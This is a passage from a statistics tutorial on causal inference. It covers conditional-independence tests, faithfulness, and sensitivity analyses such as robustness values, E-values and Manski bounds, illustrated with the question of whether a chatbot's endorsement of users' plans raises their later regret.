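| Neutral reply | 28.6% | 38.5% | 15.7% | 17.7% |

Among users who received the same kind of reply, regret is 2 points lower under the newer version. Detecting this difference with 80% power at the 5% level takes about 14,400 conversations. With 2,000 conversations, the power is about 18%, so the empty adjustment set passes the test in about 82% of samples, and the evaluator then reports an effect of 11 points.

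R1 offers some protection because it also requires version and regret to be dependent before the evaluator controls for the reply. But regret differs between versions by only 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points, which a test on 2,000 conversations detects in about 13% of samples, so R1 usually won't apply. R2 then applies, because the version is clearly related to endorsement and apparently unrelated to regret, which under R2 means that endorsement has no effect. In more than two thirds of samples, neither test rejects independence. An evaluator who relies on the version being a known cause of endorsement would then report 11 points, while one who uses R2 on the same data would report zero.

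### Reporting what a passed test rules out

To calculate the test's power in advance, the evaluator must specify an alternative. A natural choice is a confounder strong enough to change the company's decision. For a bias of 6 points, the linear approximation used for the Huber–Kueck test gives a difference of about 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 points between versions, close to the exact figure of 2. The report could then state that the adjustment passed a test with only 18% power to detect confounding that would account for more than half the estimate.

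A confidence interval is even more informative. With 2,000 conversations, the 95% interval for the difference between versions extends about 3.7 points either side of the observed difference. Dividing 3.7 by 0.3 gives about 12 points, so even an observed difference of zero is compatible with a bias larger than the 11-point estimate.

Raising the p-value threshold helps a little. At the 5% level, 95% of sound adjustments pass, but so do 82% of adjustments confounded as badly as this one. If the evaluator requires a p-value above 0.5, those rates fall to 50% and 31%. A pass is then better evidence, but the evaluator rejects half the sound adjustments. Sharma, Hofman and Watts could use an even stricter threshold because they had so many candidates, but someone with one anchor and one effect to estimate usually can't.

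Huber and Kueck's reversed test deals with the asymmetry directly, because the adjustment passes only if the data show that any violation is small. Statisticians call this an equivalence test, and the largest tolerable violation is its margin. If the evaluator would accept a bias of 2 points, the margin for the difference between versions is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 points, and the adjustment passes if the 90% confidence interval lies between −0.6 and 0.6. A sound adjustment would need more than 170,000 conversations to have an 80% chance of passing. With an anchor that changed endorsement by 60 points instead of 30, it would need about a third as many, so looking for a stronger anchor can help more than collecting more logs. The evaluator should choose the margin before seeing the result, since any result would pass with a wide enough margin.

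### A test valid for every distribution has no power

More data can fix low power caused by a small sample, but conditional-independence tests also have a limitation that holds at any sample size. In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2018) studied tests that control for a continuous variable. They proved that if such a test wrongly rejects at most 5% of the time for every distribution with conditional independence, it also rejects at most 5% of the time for every distribution without it, which is no better than rejecting one dataset in 20 at random.

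To see why, suppose commitment is a continuous score, and version and regret are dependent given that score. Now alter each score very slightly. Keep the first eight decimals and make the ninth 1 for users of the newer version and 0 for users of the older one. The data look the same as before, but the score now reveals the version, so the version carries no further information about regret. Version and regret have become exactly independent given the score. A test that rejected independence on the original data will almost always reject it on the altered data too, where rejecting is a mistake. To avoid that mistake, it would have to stop rejecting on the original data. (An analyst could design a test that checks the ninth decimal, so the full proof considers a large number of ways to hide the information.)

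The theorem doesn't apply if the only control is a yes/no flag, because the evaluator can test for independence separately in each group. It also doesn't apply if the evaluator knows how the anchor is distributed given the controls. Under random assignment, the evaluator knows this for pretreatment controls. But the important test also controls for endorsement, which happens after assignment, so the evaluator would need to know how often each version endorses the plans of each kind of user.

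Nobody believes that commitment scores secretly encode the model version. Shah and Peters's practical conclusion is that analysts have to exclude such possibilities by assumption, and should choose a test whose assumptions they can judge. Their own test, the generalised covariance measure, replaces the problem with two predictions:

1. Predict the anchor from the control variables, including the treatment.
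2. Predict the outcome from the same variables.
3. For each conversation, multiply the two prediction errors to get Rᵢ.
4. Compute T = √n × mean(R) / sd(R), and reject independence if T is too far from zero for a standard normal variable.

If the anchor and the outcome are conditionally independent, knowing that one prediction was too high doesn't help predict the error in the other, so the products of the two errors should average zero. The test is valid if the predictions are close enough to the true conditional averages that the product of their mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n. This is a fairly mild requirement, and most analysts have more experience judging predictions than an entire joint distribution. However, like the first of Huber and Kueck's tests, this test can miss dependences that average out to zero.

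### No sample size is always large enough

*Uniform consistency in causal inference* (Robins, Scheines and colleagues, 2003) distinguishes two guarantees. A method is pointwise consistent if its probability of error falls to zero as the sample grows, whatever the true distribution. It is uniformly consistent if there is also a single sample size that keeps the probability of a serious error below, say, 5% for every distribution that the assumptions allow. If a method is only pointwise consistent, the sample size you need depends on the true distribution, which you don't know.

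Robins and colleagues studied the same setup as R1, with possible hidden confounders. Under the Markov condition and faithfulness, there are pointwise consistent tests of the treatment's effect, but no uniformly consistent ones.

Faithfulness rules out exact cancellation but allows distributions arbitrarily close to it. In a linear example from the paper, a treatment affects an outcome with strength 0.72, while a hidden variable affects the treatment with strength 0.9 and the outcome with strength −0.8. The correlation between treatment and outcome is 0.72 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0, despite the large effect. Changing −0.8 to −0.79 restores faithfulness, but the correlation is then only 0.009, which takes about 97,000 observations to detect, and changing it to −0.799 raises that number to nearly 10 million.

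A weak anchor also makes confounding harder to detect. If the newer version in the distress example raised endorsement by 3 points instead of 30, with the same overall endorsement rate, the estimate would still be 6 points too high, but detecting the confounding would take about 1.6 million conversations instead of 14,400.

Robins and colleagues also proved that, under these assumptions, no confidence interval can both cover the true effect at its stated rate for every allowed distribution and eventually exclude the wrong values as the sample grows. Randomising the treatment removes this problem.

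These results concern the worst case, and Robins and colleagues discuss a Bayesian reply. As the sample grows, the distributions that could still mislead the analyst lie closer to exact cancellation, so an analyst with a smooth prior over effect strengths gives them less weight. But this reply depends on assigning a non-negligible probability to there being no hidden confounder, which Robins and Wasserman think is usually unjustified.

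Another response is to strengthen the faithfulness assumption. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (Zhang and Spirtes, 2012) assumes that whenever the graph does not imply that two variables are independent given the controls, their partial correlation (the correlation left after linear adjustment for the controls) is larger than some fixed number λ. Under this assumption, standard algorithms such as FCI are uniformly consistent for linear models with normally distributed noise, even with hidden confounders.

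With 2,000 observations, a test reliably detects only partial correlations above about 0.06, so trusting a finding of independence requires assuming that any nonzero partial correlation is at least that large. The evaluator needs this assumption in the distress example, but it is false there because the partial correlation between version and regret given endorsement is about 0.02.

Zhang and Spirtes also propose a weaker condition, under which a small partial correlation implies a small direct effect. The condition allows weak arrows, so the method has to return "no conclusion" when a correlation it relies on, such as the one between the anchor and the treatment, is too weak. Rejecting weak anchors is sensible anyway, but the condition doesn't generally restore uniform consistency if there may be hidden confounders.

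### Near-violations of faithfulness are common

How often is strong faithfulness true? Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, generated random linear systems of 10 variables, each linked to two others on average, with strengths drawn evenly between −1 and 1. They counted a system as a near-violation if any partial correlation that should have been nonzero was below λ:

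| λ | Near-violations | Observations needed to detect a correlation of λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Nearly all | About 800 |
| 0.01 | About 90% | About 78,000 |
| 0.001 | About 70% | About 7.8 million |

The last column assumes 80% power at the 5% level. The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact violations have probability zero. When three variables are all linked, the strengths of the arrows form a three-dimensional space, and each way of violating faithfulness is a surface in it. Each surface has zero volume, but the region close to it has positive volume. Adding variables and links makes the surfaces more numerous and more curved, until most of the space is close to at least one of them.

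The high percentages overstate the danger for R1, because R1 needs only a few of these correlations, while a system counted as a near-violation if any one of its correlations was weak. Many near-violations came from weak arrows rather than from cancellation. Excluding weak arrows helped in sparse graphs but made little difference in dense ones, where strong effects have more ways to cancel. A known time order also reduces the need for faithfulness, but none of the systems that Uhler and colleagues generated had hidden confounders, the evaluator's main worry.

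Effect strengths in real systems are unlikely to be evenly spread, and if weak effects are more common than strong ones, near-violations are more common too. Near-violations also occur outside linear models. *Faithfulness and learning hypergraphs from discrete distributions* (2014) calculates their share for categorical data.

Spirtes and Zhang (2014), in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*, accept that strong faithfulness may be false with high probability in many fields. They instead use a weaker assumption that applies only to groups of three variables that are all linked to each other, and prove that it allows uniformly consistent estimation in linear models with normal noise. They say it is unclear whether their assumption is substantially more likely to hold than strong faithfulness.

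### Choosing a test

Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, survey the tests in common use. The main types differ in what they can detect and in how they fail:

| Type | What it looks for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Partial correlation | A linear association after linear adjustment | Misses curved relationships, and can find false ones if the controls have curved effects |
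| Contingency table | Unexpected counts within each combination of control values | Most combinations contain too few cases |
| Regression | Whether the anchor helps to predict the outcome once the model includes the controls | The model has the wrong form |
| Generalised covariance measure | Prediction errors that tend to go together | Poor predictions, or dependences that average out |
| Kernel | Almost any dependence, including curved ones | Sensitive to its settings, slow on large samples, and mainly built for continuous variables |
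| Nearest neighbours with permutation | Information shared by anchor and outcome among similar cases | With many controls, few cases are really similar |

For yes/no data with one or two controls, a contingency table is the obvious choice. Ten yes/no controls plus the reply produce 2,048 combinations, so 10,000 conversations provide fewer than five per combination on average. Regression or the generalised covariance measure is then more practical.

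Averin and colleagues warn that tests lose power as the number of controls grows. For partial correlation, the usual test multiplies a transformed correlation by √(n − k − 3), where n is the number of observations and k is the number of controls. With 2,000 observations, adding 30 controls lowers this factor only from 44.7 to 44.4. The loss of power is much greater for contingency tables, or when the controls almost determine the anchor.

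Permutation tests avoid assumptions about the distribution of the test statistic. To test plain independence, the analyst shuffles one variable among all users many times and checks how often the association is as strong as in the real data. For conditional independence, the analyst can shuffle the version within groups of users who have the same reply and control values, because shuffling it among everyone would also destroy its relation to endorsement. If the controls are continuous, no two users match exactly, so the analyst has to shuffle among similar users and assume that the remaining differences don't matter.

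The evaluator can check any of these tests on simulated logs, for example by keeping the real versions, replies and controls but generating regret from a fitted model that omits the version. If the test rejects in far more than 5% of the simulated datasets, its p-values are too small. The evaluator can then add a 2-point difference between versions to the simulation to see how often the test would detect the confounding in the distress example.

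### Many tests on the same data

Suppose an evaluator tests 20 adjustment sets, all invalid, and each test has 90% power. If the tests were independent, at least one set would pass in 88% of samples (1 − 0.9²⁰). Tests on the same conversations are correlated, which usually lowers this figure, but a long search will still tend to find sets that pass by luck.

The standard Bonferroni correction worsens the evaluator's problem, which is false passes. It divides the significance level by the number of tests to prevent false rejections, and this reduces each test's power. With 20 tests, the level falls from 5% to 0.25%, and the power to detect the distress confounding with 14,400 conversations falls from 80% to 41%. Dividing the level does help with equivalence tests, because their significance level limits the probability of a false pass.

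In algorithms such as PC, one wrong test result can lead to others. Averin and colleagues point out that the resulting graph may be wrong even if an analyst controls the share of false discoveries among individual tests.

One safeguard is to search for a set in one half of the data, then test it again and estimate the effect in the other half. The evaluator should also report how many sets they tried and the estimate from every set that passed. With enough data, all valid sets give the same effect, so if one gives 5 points and another gives 11, and the difference is too large to be chance, at least one is invalid. Agreement between the estimates tells us less about whether the sets are valid, because the same hidden confounder can bias all the estimates equally.

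### Coarse and noisy measurements

Errors in a control variable leave some confounding behind. In the example with 10,000 conversations, commitment is the only confounder and the true effect is 5 points. If the commitment flag is wrong for a random 10% of users, adjusting for it gives an estimate of 8.1 points. The raw gap was 12.3 points, so the adjustment removes a little over half of the confounding.

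With enough data, the independence test would detect this. Among endorsed users flagged "uncommitted", for example, regret is 2.5 points lower under the newer version because fewer of them are actually committed. But in some of the other groups the difference is well below 1 point. With 10,000 conversations, a test that pools the groups would reject independence in only about a quarter of samples.

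Using a yes/no flag for something that comes in degrees, like commitment, has a similar effect. Averin and colleagues explain that testing with categories instead of the original score also changes the hypothesis being tested, so two variables can be independent given the exact score but dependent given "high" or "low". Two categories are too few if the estimate changes noticeably when the evaluator uses ten.

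Errors in measuring the outcome make a bad adjustment more likely to pass the test. If a random 10% of users answer the regret question incorrectly, the 2-point difference in the distress example shrinks to 1.6 points, and detecting it takes about 27,000 conversations instead of 14,400. This loss of power isn't visible in the test result, but the evaluator can ask some users the same question again a few days later and use the rate of changed answers in the power calculation.

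### Several conversations from the same user

Most independence tests assume that the observations are independent of each other. Logs often violate this assumption, because one user may contribute many conversations, and a person who regrets one decision may be more likely to regret the next.

Suppose 2,000 users have five conversations each, each user gets only one version of the system, and the outcomes of any two conversations from the same user have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of a comparison between versions is then 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2 times what a standard test assumes. The 10,000 conversations provide about as much information as 4,500 independent ones, and a test at the nominal 5% level falsely rejects independence between version and outcome about 19% of the time.

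Treating conversations from the same user as independent can lead the evaluator to discard a valid adjustment set. It can also lead them to accept an anchor that has no real association with the outcome, since R1 requires one test to reject and another not to. A sharp rise in p-values when the evaluator keeps only one conversation per user is a sign of this problem. The evaluator can avoid discarding data by keeping all the conversations and resampling whole users to calculate standard errors. A permutation test should likewise shuffle versions between users, not between conversations.

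### Proposals to rely less on exact independence

Two papers from 2026 argue that the field should stop treating exact independence as its main evidence. One of them, *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (Soares, Koukorinis and colleagues, 2026), addresses the same problem as R1. Because data cannot distinguish exact independence from a very weak dependence, the paper replaces faithfulness with a quantitative condition called naturalness, under which the strength of the observed associations limits the strength of the causal ones.

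In the distress example, a small difference between versions would then imply a limit on how much distress could be confounding the estimate. Soares and colleagues learn this limit from earlier problems of the same kind in which researchers had both observational data and a randomised trial, because the logs alone can't supply it. Their method gives a range for the effect instead of a single number. This suits the evaluator, since a company may have run many experiments on its chatbot's behaviour. But somebody has to decide which experiments are similar enough, and a range learned from experiments on tone or length may not apply to endorsement.

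Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, argue that interventions should take precedence over independence tests. They reject the idea that causal effects cancel only by unlikely coincidence. In a cell, for instance, one gene may compensate for a change in another and keep a third one's activity stable. Engineered systems often compensate in the same way. A company that adjusts its chatbot until complaints stop rising could produce this cancellation deliberately, by adding just enough warnings to offset the harm from endorsements.

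Their method allows effects to cancel, except that setting a variable must change any variable it affects directly and by no other route. But the researcher must be able to set the variables, sometimes several at once, and there must be no hidden confounders. A company can set its chatbot's endorsements and warnings, but not its users' distress or commitment. If it can randomise endorsement, it can also estimate the effect on regret without first learning a graph.

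## How far hidden confounders and wrong graphs can move the estimate

Sometimes no adjustment set passes the independence tests, or the only one that passes has faced a very weak test. The evaluator can still take the 5-point estimate from adjusting for commitment and use a sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. The analysis can't show whether such a confounder exists, but it lets the evaluator and a critic argue about its strength. This is more productive than arguing about whether there could be one, since there nearly always could.

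### Impact times imbalance

Let distress (U) be a hidden yes/no confounder. Among users with the same commitment, suppose the probability of regret is

P(Y = 1 | x, u) = a + τx + γu,

where τ is the effect of endorsement and γ is the extra regret among distressed users. The logs don't contain U, so the evaluator sees only averages over it: a + τ + γP(U = 1 | X = 1) after endorsement, and a + γP(U = 1 | X = 0) after a neutral reply. Subtracting gives

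observed difference = τ + γδ, where δ = P(U = 1 | X = 1) − P(U = 1 | X = 0).

The omitted-variable bias is therefore γδ, which *Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) summarises as the confounder's impact times its imbalance. In the earlier distress example, an impact of 20 points and an imbalance of 30 percentage points produced the bias of 6 points. Distress would remove the whole 5-point estimate here if it had an impact of 20 points and an imbalance of 25 percentage points, or an impact of 10 points and an imbalance of 50 percentage points.

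Cinelli and Hazlett apply this to a survey from Darfur, in which people injured in attacks on their villages scored 0.097 higher than uninjured people on a 0-to-1 scale of favourable attitudes to peace. A critic might suspect that people in the village centre were injured more often and also thought differently about peace. If the injured were 25 percentage points more likely to live in the centre, living there would have to raise the score by about 0.4 to explain the result, which is hard to believe in small, fairly uniform villages.

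### The robustness value

Impact and imbalance are easy to interpret for a yes/no confounder, but for something like political attitudes they depend on the units, and they don't extend easily to several confounders acting together. Cinelli and Hazlett instead use partial R², the share of the variance left over after the controls that the confounder explains. For a linear regression with standard error se and df degrees of freedom, the size of the bias is

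se × √(df × R²_Y × R²_X / (1 − R²_X)),

where R²_X is the confounder's share of the remaining variance in the treatment, and R²_Y is its share of the remaining variance in the outcome, given the treatment. With several confounders, this is an upper limit.

The robustness value is how large both shares would have to be, if they were equal, to reduce the estimate to zero:

RV = ½ (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²), where f = t / √df.

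In the 10,000 conversations, t is about 5.8 and f about 0.058, so the robustness value is 5.6%. A confounder that explained 5.6% of the remaining variance in both endorsement and regret would remove the effect, and one that explained less of both could not. Explaining 3.7% of both would be enough to make the estimate statistically insignificant. A confounder that explained all the remaining variance in regret would have to explain only 0.33% of the remaining variance in endorsement to remove the effect. The corresponding figures for Darfur are 13.9%, 7.6% and 2.2%.

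More conversations would not raise the 5.6%, since 100 times as many would make both t and √df ten times as large. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) reports that Chernozhukov and colleagues extended the approach to models that don't assume linear relationships, and *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) extends it to treatments that reach whole groups at once, as when an employer gives a chatbot to some offices and not others.

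### Is a confounder that strong plausible?

Cinelli and Hazlett refuse to set a threshold for a good robustness value, because that depends on what the analyst knows about how people came to receive the treatment. They suggest comparing the hidden confounder with an observed one. Here the observed confounder is commitment, which has an impact of 15 points and an imbalance of 48 points (67% of endorsed users are committed, against 18% of the others). Together, these account for the 7.3 points of confounding that adjustment removed. A hidden confounder with the same impact and imbalance would more than cancel the 5-point effect.

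Even this comparison is too lenient, because endorsement is a collider between commitment and distress. Holding it fixed associates the two and can distort the estimated impact of commitment in a regression. In one of Cinelli and Hazlett's simulations, the treatment had no effect, the hidden confounder was exactly as strong as the observed one, and the estimate was 0.5. The informal comparison suggested that adjusting for the hidden confounder would reduce the estimate to 0.31, but the correct adjusted value was zero. Cinelli and Hazlett derive a bound that corrects for this distortion. Applied to the chatbot, the bound implies that a hidden confounder explaining only 42% as much variance as commitment does could remove the effect.

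In the Darfur study, the benchmark was gender because the attackers singled out women. A confounder three times as strong as gender would reduce the estimate to 32% of its original size. A weak benchmark makes any result look robust, so the evaluator has to argue that the benchmark is among the strongest predictors available.

"As strong as" can also be defined in several ways, and *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) points out that each definition leads to a different robustness check. Economists often use a ratio proposed by Emily Oster, and take a value of 1 to mean that hidden and observed variables are equally related to the treatment. Cinelli and Hazlett show that the ratio can equal 1 when the hidden variable is only half as strongly related to both treatment and outcome as the observed ones. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) adds that earlier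 methods can mislead if the controls are correlated with the hidden variable, as commitment and distress may well be.

### Rosenbaum's bounds

Paul Rosenbaum's bounds, which the textbook chapter *Sensitivity Analysis and Robustness Checks* covers for matched studies, limit only the confounder's relation to the treatment. To apply them, we can pair users who have the same commitment but received different replies, which gives 2,500 pairs from the logs. In about 730 pairs, exactly one user would regret the decision, and in about 428 of those (59%), that user would be the one whose reply endorsed it.

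If endorsement had no effect and there were no hidden confounder, the split should be even. If a hidden confounder could make one user's odds of endorsement up to Γ times the other's, the endorsed user could be the one with regrets in up to Γ/(1 + Γ) of these pairs, even without any effect. At Γ = 1.25 that limit is 55.6%, and a one-sided test at the 5% level no longer rejects the hypothesis of no effect.

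Commitment multiplies the odds of endorsement by nine, so 1.25 is a low threshold. But the method is pessimistic because it allows the confounder to determine almost perfectly which of the two users regrets the decision.

### The E-value

A related argument helped settle whether smoking causes lung cancer. Ronald Fisher had suggested that some people's constitution might lead them both to smoke and to develop cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues answered in 1959 that a factor that explained the whole association would have to be related to both smoking and cancer at least as strongly, in risk ratios, as smoking and cancer are to each other (Leppälä, 2023, *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios*).

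VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, turn a sharper version into a single number. Let R_Y be the largest ratio by which regret differs between levels of the confounder, among users with the same kind of reply. Let R_X be the largest ratio by which any level of the confounder is more common among endorsed users. The confounder can then inflate the observed risk ratio by at most

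B = R_X R_Y / (R_X + R_Y − 1).

The E-value is the common size of R_X and R_Y at which B equals the observed risk ratio RR:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

For a risk difference, *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* computes the E-value from the ratio of the two adjusted risks. Here that ratio is 21/16 = 1.31, which gives an E-value of about 1.95. A confounder that was 1.95 times as common among endorsed users and made regret 1.95 times as likely could explain the whole effect. So could one with ratios of 1.5 and 3.5, but not one with either ratio below 1.31. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio is 1.19, which gives an E-value of 1.67.

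B is the most that a confounder of a given strength could inflate the risk ratio, and the actual inflation may be smaller. In the earlier example, distress tripled regret after a neutral reply and was 1.86 times as common among endorsed users, so B is 1.44, but distress inflated the risk ratio by a factor of 1.32. The E-value of 1.95 is also not a probability. VanderWeele and Ding consider the evidence reasonably strong that formula feeding raises deaths from respiratory infection, where the E-value is 7.2. They are much less confident that breastfeeding prevents childhood leukaemia, where it is 1.8, which is closer to the E-value for the chatbot result.

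The E-value also depends on how the evaluator codes the outcome. The share of users *without* regret is 79% after endorsement and 84% after a neutral reply, a ratio of 1.06, which gives an E-value of 1.32. This is consistent with the E-value for regret because R_Y now concerns the absence of regret, but a reader can't judge either E-value without knowing how the outcome was coded.

#### Why critics distrust it

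The E-value is just a transformation of the risk ratio and contains no information about actual confounders. Sjölander and Greenland (2022), in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, tested the consequences using data on 288,253 Swedish cancer patients, with the use of certain painkillers as the treatment and a later psychiatric diagnosis as the outcome. They assumed that 14 recorded covariates were the complete set of confounders, then treated them as unmeasured.

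With no controls, the risk ratio was 1.24 instead of 1.15, a bias of 7%, and the E-value was 1.79. The true values of R_X and R_Y were 9.93 and 261, which are so large because each is a maximum over every combination of the 14 confounders, including very rare ones. These values imply only that the true risk ratio was at least 0.13.

The example shows how two seemingly conflicting criticisms of the E-value can both be right, as Sjölander and Greenland conclude. John Ioannidis and colleagues warned that a high E-value gives false comfort, because dozens of modest confounders could together exceed it. Greenland had objected that a low E-value can be needlessly alarming, because controlling for variables such as age also removes much of the confounding by factors correlated with age.

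Researchers have also used E-values carelessly. Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020), in *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies*, found 516 E-values in 87 papers, but only 14 of the papers concluded that confounding probably threatened their results. *State Trends of Cannabis Liberalization as a Causal Driver* treats an E-value of 1.25 as the usual minimum for a causal relationship, though a risk ratio of about 1.04 is enough to reach it.

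VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, set no such cut-off. They ask authors to name the likely confounders, report E-values for both the estimate and the confidence limit, and compare these with the associations of measured covariates. They think that if three or four important known confounders are missing, the analyst probably shouldn't use the data at all. They defend the method by noting that 52 of 69 comparison papers without E-values didn't discuss hidden confounding. Reporting an E-value is better than ignoring hidden confounding, but an evaluator who can describe the suspected confounder will learn more from its impact and imbalance.

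### Bounds that assume nothing about confounding

Charles Manski's 1990 approach drops all assumptions about the confounder and fills in the missing outcomes with the worst and best possibilities. Of the 10,000 users, 4,500 received endorsement and 1,125 of them regretted their decision. Had everyone received endorsement, between none and all of the other 5,500 would have joined them, so P(regret | do(endorsement)) lies between 11.25% and 66.25%. By the same reasoning, P(regret | do(neutral reply)) lies between 7% and 52%. The effect is therefore somewhere between

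11.25 − 52 = −40.75 points and 66.25 − 7 = +59.25 points.

For a yes/no treatment and outcome, this range is always 100 points wide and includes zero. Neither more data nor controlling for commitment narrows it.

Two modest assumptions narrow the range to 0 to 5 points. The first is that endorsement never prevents regret, so the effect can't be negative. The second is that endorsed users would be at least as prone to regret as equally committed users who received neutral replies if both groups had received the same reply, whether endorsing or neutral. The effect then can't exceed the adjusted difference. The first assumption is doubtful, since encouragement could help some people carry out a good plan.

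*Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* recommends setting limits on quantities that experts can judge directly, such as the probability that an infection's antibodies disappear without treatment. An evaluator might assume that each missing regret rate is between half and twice the rate observed among equally committed users who received that reply. The effect then lies between −8.9 and 19.3 points.

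### Bounding a new model's effect from an earlier trial

A company may have a randomised trial of an earlier model but not of the current one. Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, bound the new model's effect by running it on the old trial's cases. Their method is for systems whose predictions have a right answer, such as a diagnosis, which someone later records and which the prediction doesn't influence. It assumes that:

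- a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one;
- people rely more on a better-performing model, so its correct predictions help at least as much and its mistakes harm at least as much;
- if a model makes a neutral prediction, such as raising no alert, its performance makes no difference.

Suppose a patient has pneumonia and the new model, which has a precision of 0.7, correctly predicts it. In the trial, a model with a precision of 0.8 also predicted pneumonia, and a poor model predicted bronchitis. The average outcome of such patients under the 0.8 model is an upper bound for the new model, and their average outcome under the poor model is a lower bound. Without such a comparison, the method uses the worst or best possible outcome as the bound, as Manski's method does.

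Zhang and colleagues tried this on simulated bail decisions, using the characteristics of real defendants and an outcome between 0 and 1. The trial model raised alerts for 28% of defendants and the new one for 80%. The bounds were 0.43 and 0.76, and the true value was 0.73. That range is 0.33 wide, compared with 0.70 for an earlier method that ignored correctness. With only records from before any model was in use, the range was 0.14 wide for a model that raised few alerts and 0.45 wide for one that raised many. The simulated judges were set up to rely more on models with higher precision, so the simulation doesn't test whether real judges do.

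Trial data can refute the assumptions. If two models disagreed and patients did better under the model that was wrong, the first assumption is false. Passing this check is weaker evidence than failing it, because the check compares averages and covers only models already in the trial.

Whether to endorse a plan has no right answer in this sense, unless a panel rates each plan's soundness from the user's first message. Even then, endorsing a sound plan might increase regret by making the user careless. The method suits a diagnostic tool or a fraud detector much better than our chatbot.

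### Missing and reversed arrows

The calculations for hidden confounders assume the rest of the graph is correct. If the evaluator leaves out the arrow from commitment to endorsement, the graph shows nothing to adjust for, and the estimate is the raw 12.3 points. Other omissions cause little error, and the amount depends on the method. Suppose the newer model version also writes longer lists, which raise regret by 1 point, but the graph has no arrow from version to regret. With commitment fixed, the newer version is 40 points more common among endorsed users, so the adjusted estimate is too high by 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 points. An instrumental estimate divides the same 1-point error by the version's effect on endorsement, which is 0.3, so it is too high by 1/0.3 = 3.3 points.

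Reversing an arrow between two control variables, such as debt and commitment, often doesn't change the estimate if the evaluator controls for both, but a reversed arrow into a control can bias the estimate badly. Suppose the evaluator measures commitment in the day-30 survey, and a fifth of the committed users who regret their decision say they were never committed. Regret then affects recorded commitment, and adjusting for the survey answer gives an estimate of 9.9 points instead of 5, even though only 230 of 10,000 users answered wrongly.

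### A confounder labelled by a language model

Chat logs have no column for commitment, so an evaluator might have a language model read the messages and label each user. Suppose the labels in the 10,000 conversations came from such a model, and a random share e of them is wrong. Among any n users, if the model labels m as committed, the true number is on average

(m − en) / (1 − 2e).

The evaluator can apply this correction separately to the four combinations of reply and regret, then adjust using the corrected counts. If 5% of the labels are wrong, the correction lowers the estimate from 5 points to 2.4. If 10% are wrong, the estimate falls to −2.7, because adjusting for the noisy labels had left so much confounding in the original estimate.

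The evaluator therefore needs to know the error rate precisely. If people check 500 labels and find 10% wrong, the 95% interval for the error rate runs from about 7.4% to 12.6%, and the corrected estimate ranges from +0.4 to −8.3 points. The formula also assumes that errors are equally common in both directions and unrelated to the reply or to regret. A labeller that reads the whole transcript could easily break this assumption, since an enthusiastic reply makes the user look more committed. The labeller should see only the messages before the reply, and the people checking its labels should sample from all four combinations of reply and regret. *Invited commentary* (2024) recommends simulating realistic biases to guide data collection, which here could show how many labels to check.

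### Testing the graph's implied independences

An evaluator can test a hand-drawn graph. The graph implies that any two variables without a link between them are independent given the direct causes of the later one. The graph of version, commitment, endorsement and regret has two missing links, so there are two tests. Version and commitment should be independent, and version and regret should be independent given endorsement and commitment.

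If the second test fails, the cause could be a missing arrow from version to regret, hidden distress or bad commitment labels. With many variables, some tests will fail by chance or because of trivial effects. One way to judge the number of failures is to shuffle the variable names on the graph many times and count how many tests each shuffled graph fails. If the expert's graph fails 3 of 40 tests and the shuffled ones typically fail 20, the expert clearly knew something about how the variables are related.

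A graph can pass every test and still be wrong. A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables implies no independences, so it can never fail a test. Markov equivalent graphs also pass or fail together. These include the two graphs that gave estimates of 5 and 12.3 points when debt replaced the version.

### Reporting estimates from several graphs

If several graphs remain plausible, the evaluator should report the estimate under each, having listed the graphs before seeing the results. The list should include the one a critic would draw. For the chatbot, it might look like this:

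| Assumptions | Effect of endorsement on regret |
|---|---|
| Commitment precedes the reply, is the only confounder, and has exact labels | 5.0 points |
| The reply influenced the commitment score, and nothing confounds endorsement and regret | 12.3 points |
| As in the first row, but 5% of the labels are wrong at random | 2.4 points |
| As in the first row, plus a hidden confounder with commitment's impact and half its imbalance | 1.4 points |
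| No assumption about confounding | −40.8 to 59.3 points |

The evaluator chose these rows, so the share that are positive has no meaning. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) notes that the spread of estimates across sets of observed controls may reveal nothing about the bias from unobserved variables. Tjandra and colleagues advise treating even stable results as hypotheses to test in a trial.

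The table is most useful for deciding what to find out next. Asking an engineer which messages went into the commitment score would rule out either the first row or the second. A few thousand hand-checked labels would show whether the third row is realistic. For the fourth row, the company could ask a random sample of users about distress before the chatbot replies, and measure the imbalance directly.

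## Checking the estimate against randomised evidence

A sensitivity analysis considers hypothetical confounders, but a randomised experiment on the same question shows how wrong the adjusted estimate was. Few companies produce both experimental and observational estimates, because a company that has the first has little use for the second. Studies that compared the two are the best guide to how far an evaluator can trust adjustment when there is no experiment.

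### A Windows feature released in two ways

In *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, Young and Dillon (2026) studied a new Windows feature during the first two weeks of December 2022. Microsoft switched the feature on for a random 2.6% of 435,170 devices whose users had not chosen it. In a separate sample of 445,286 similar devices, 4.5% of users had already switched it on themselves. Young and Dillon don't name the feature, which allowed them to publish the data. They measured its effect on a yes/no outcome it was designed to change (the targeted outcome) and on a general measure of device performance.

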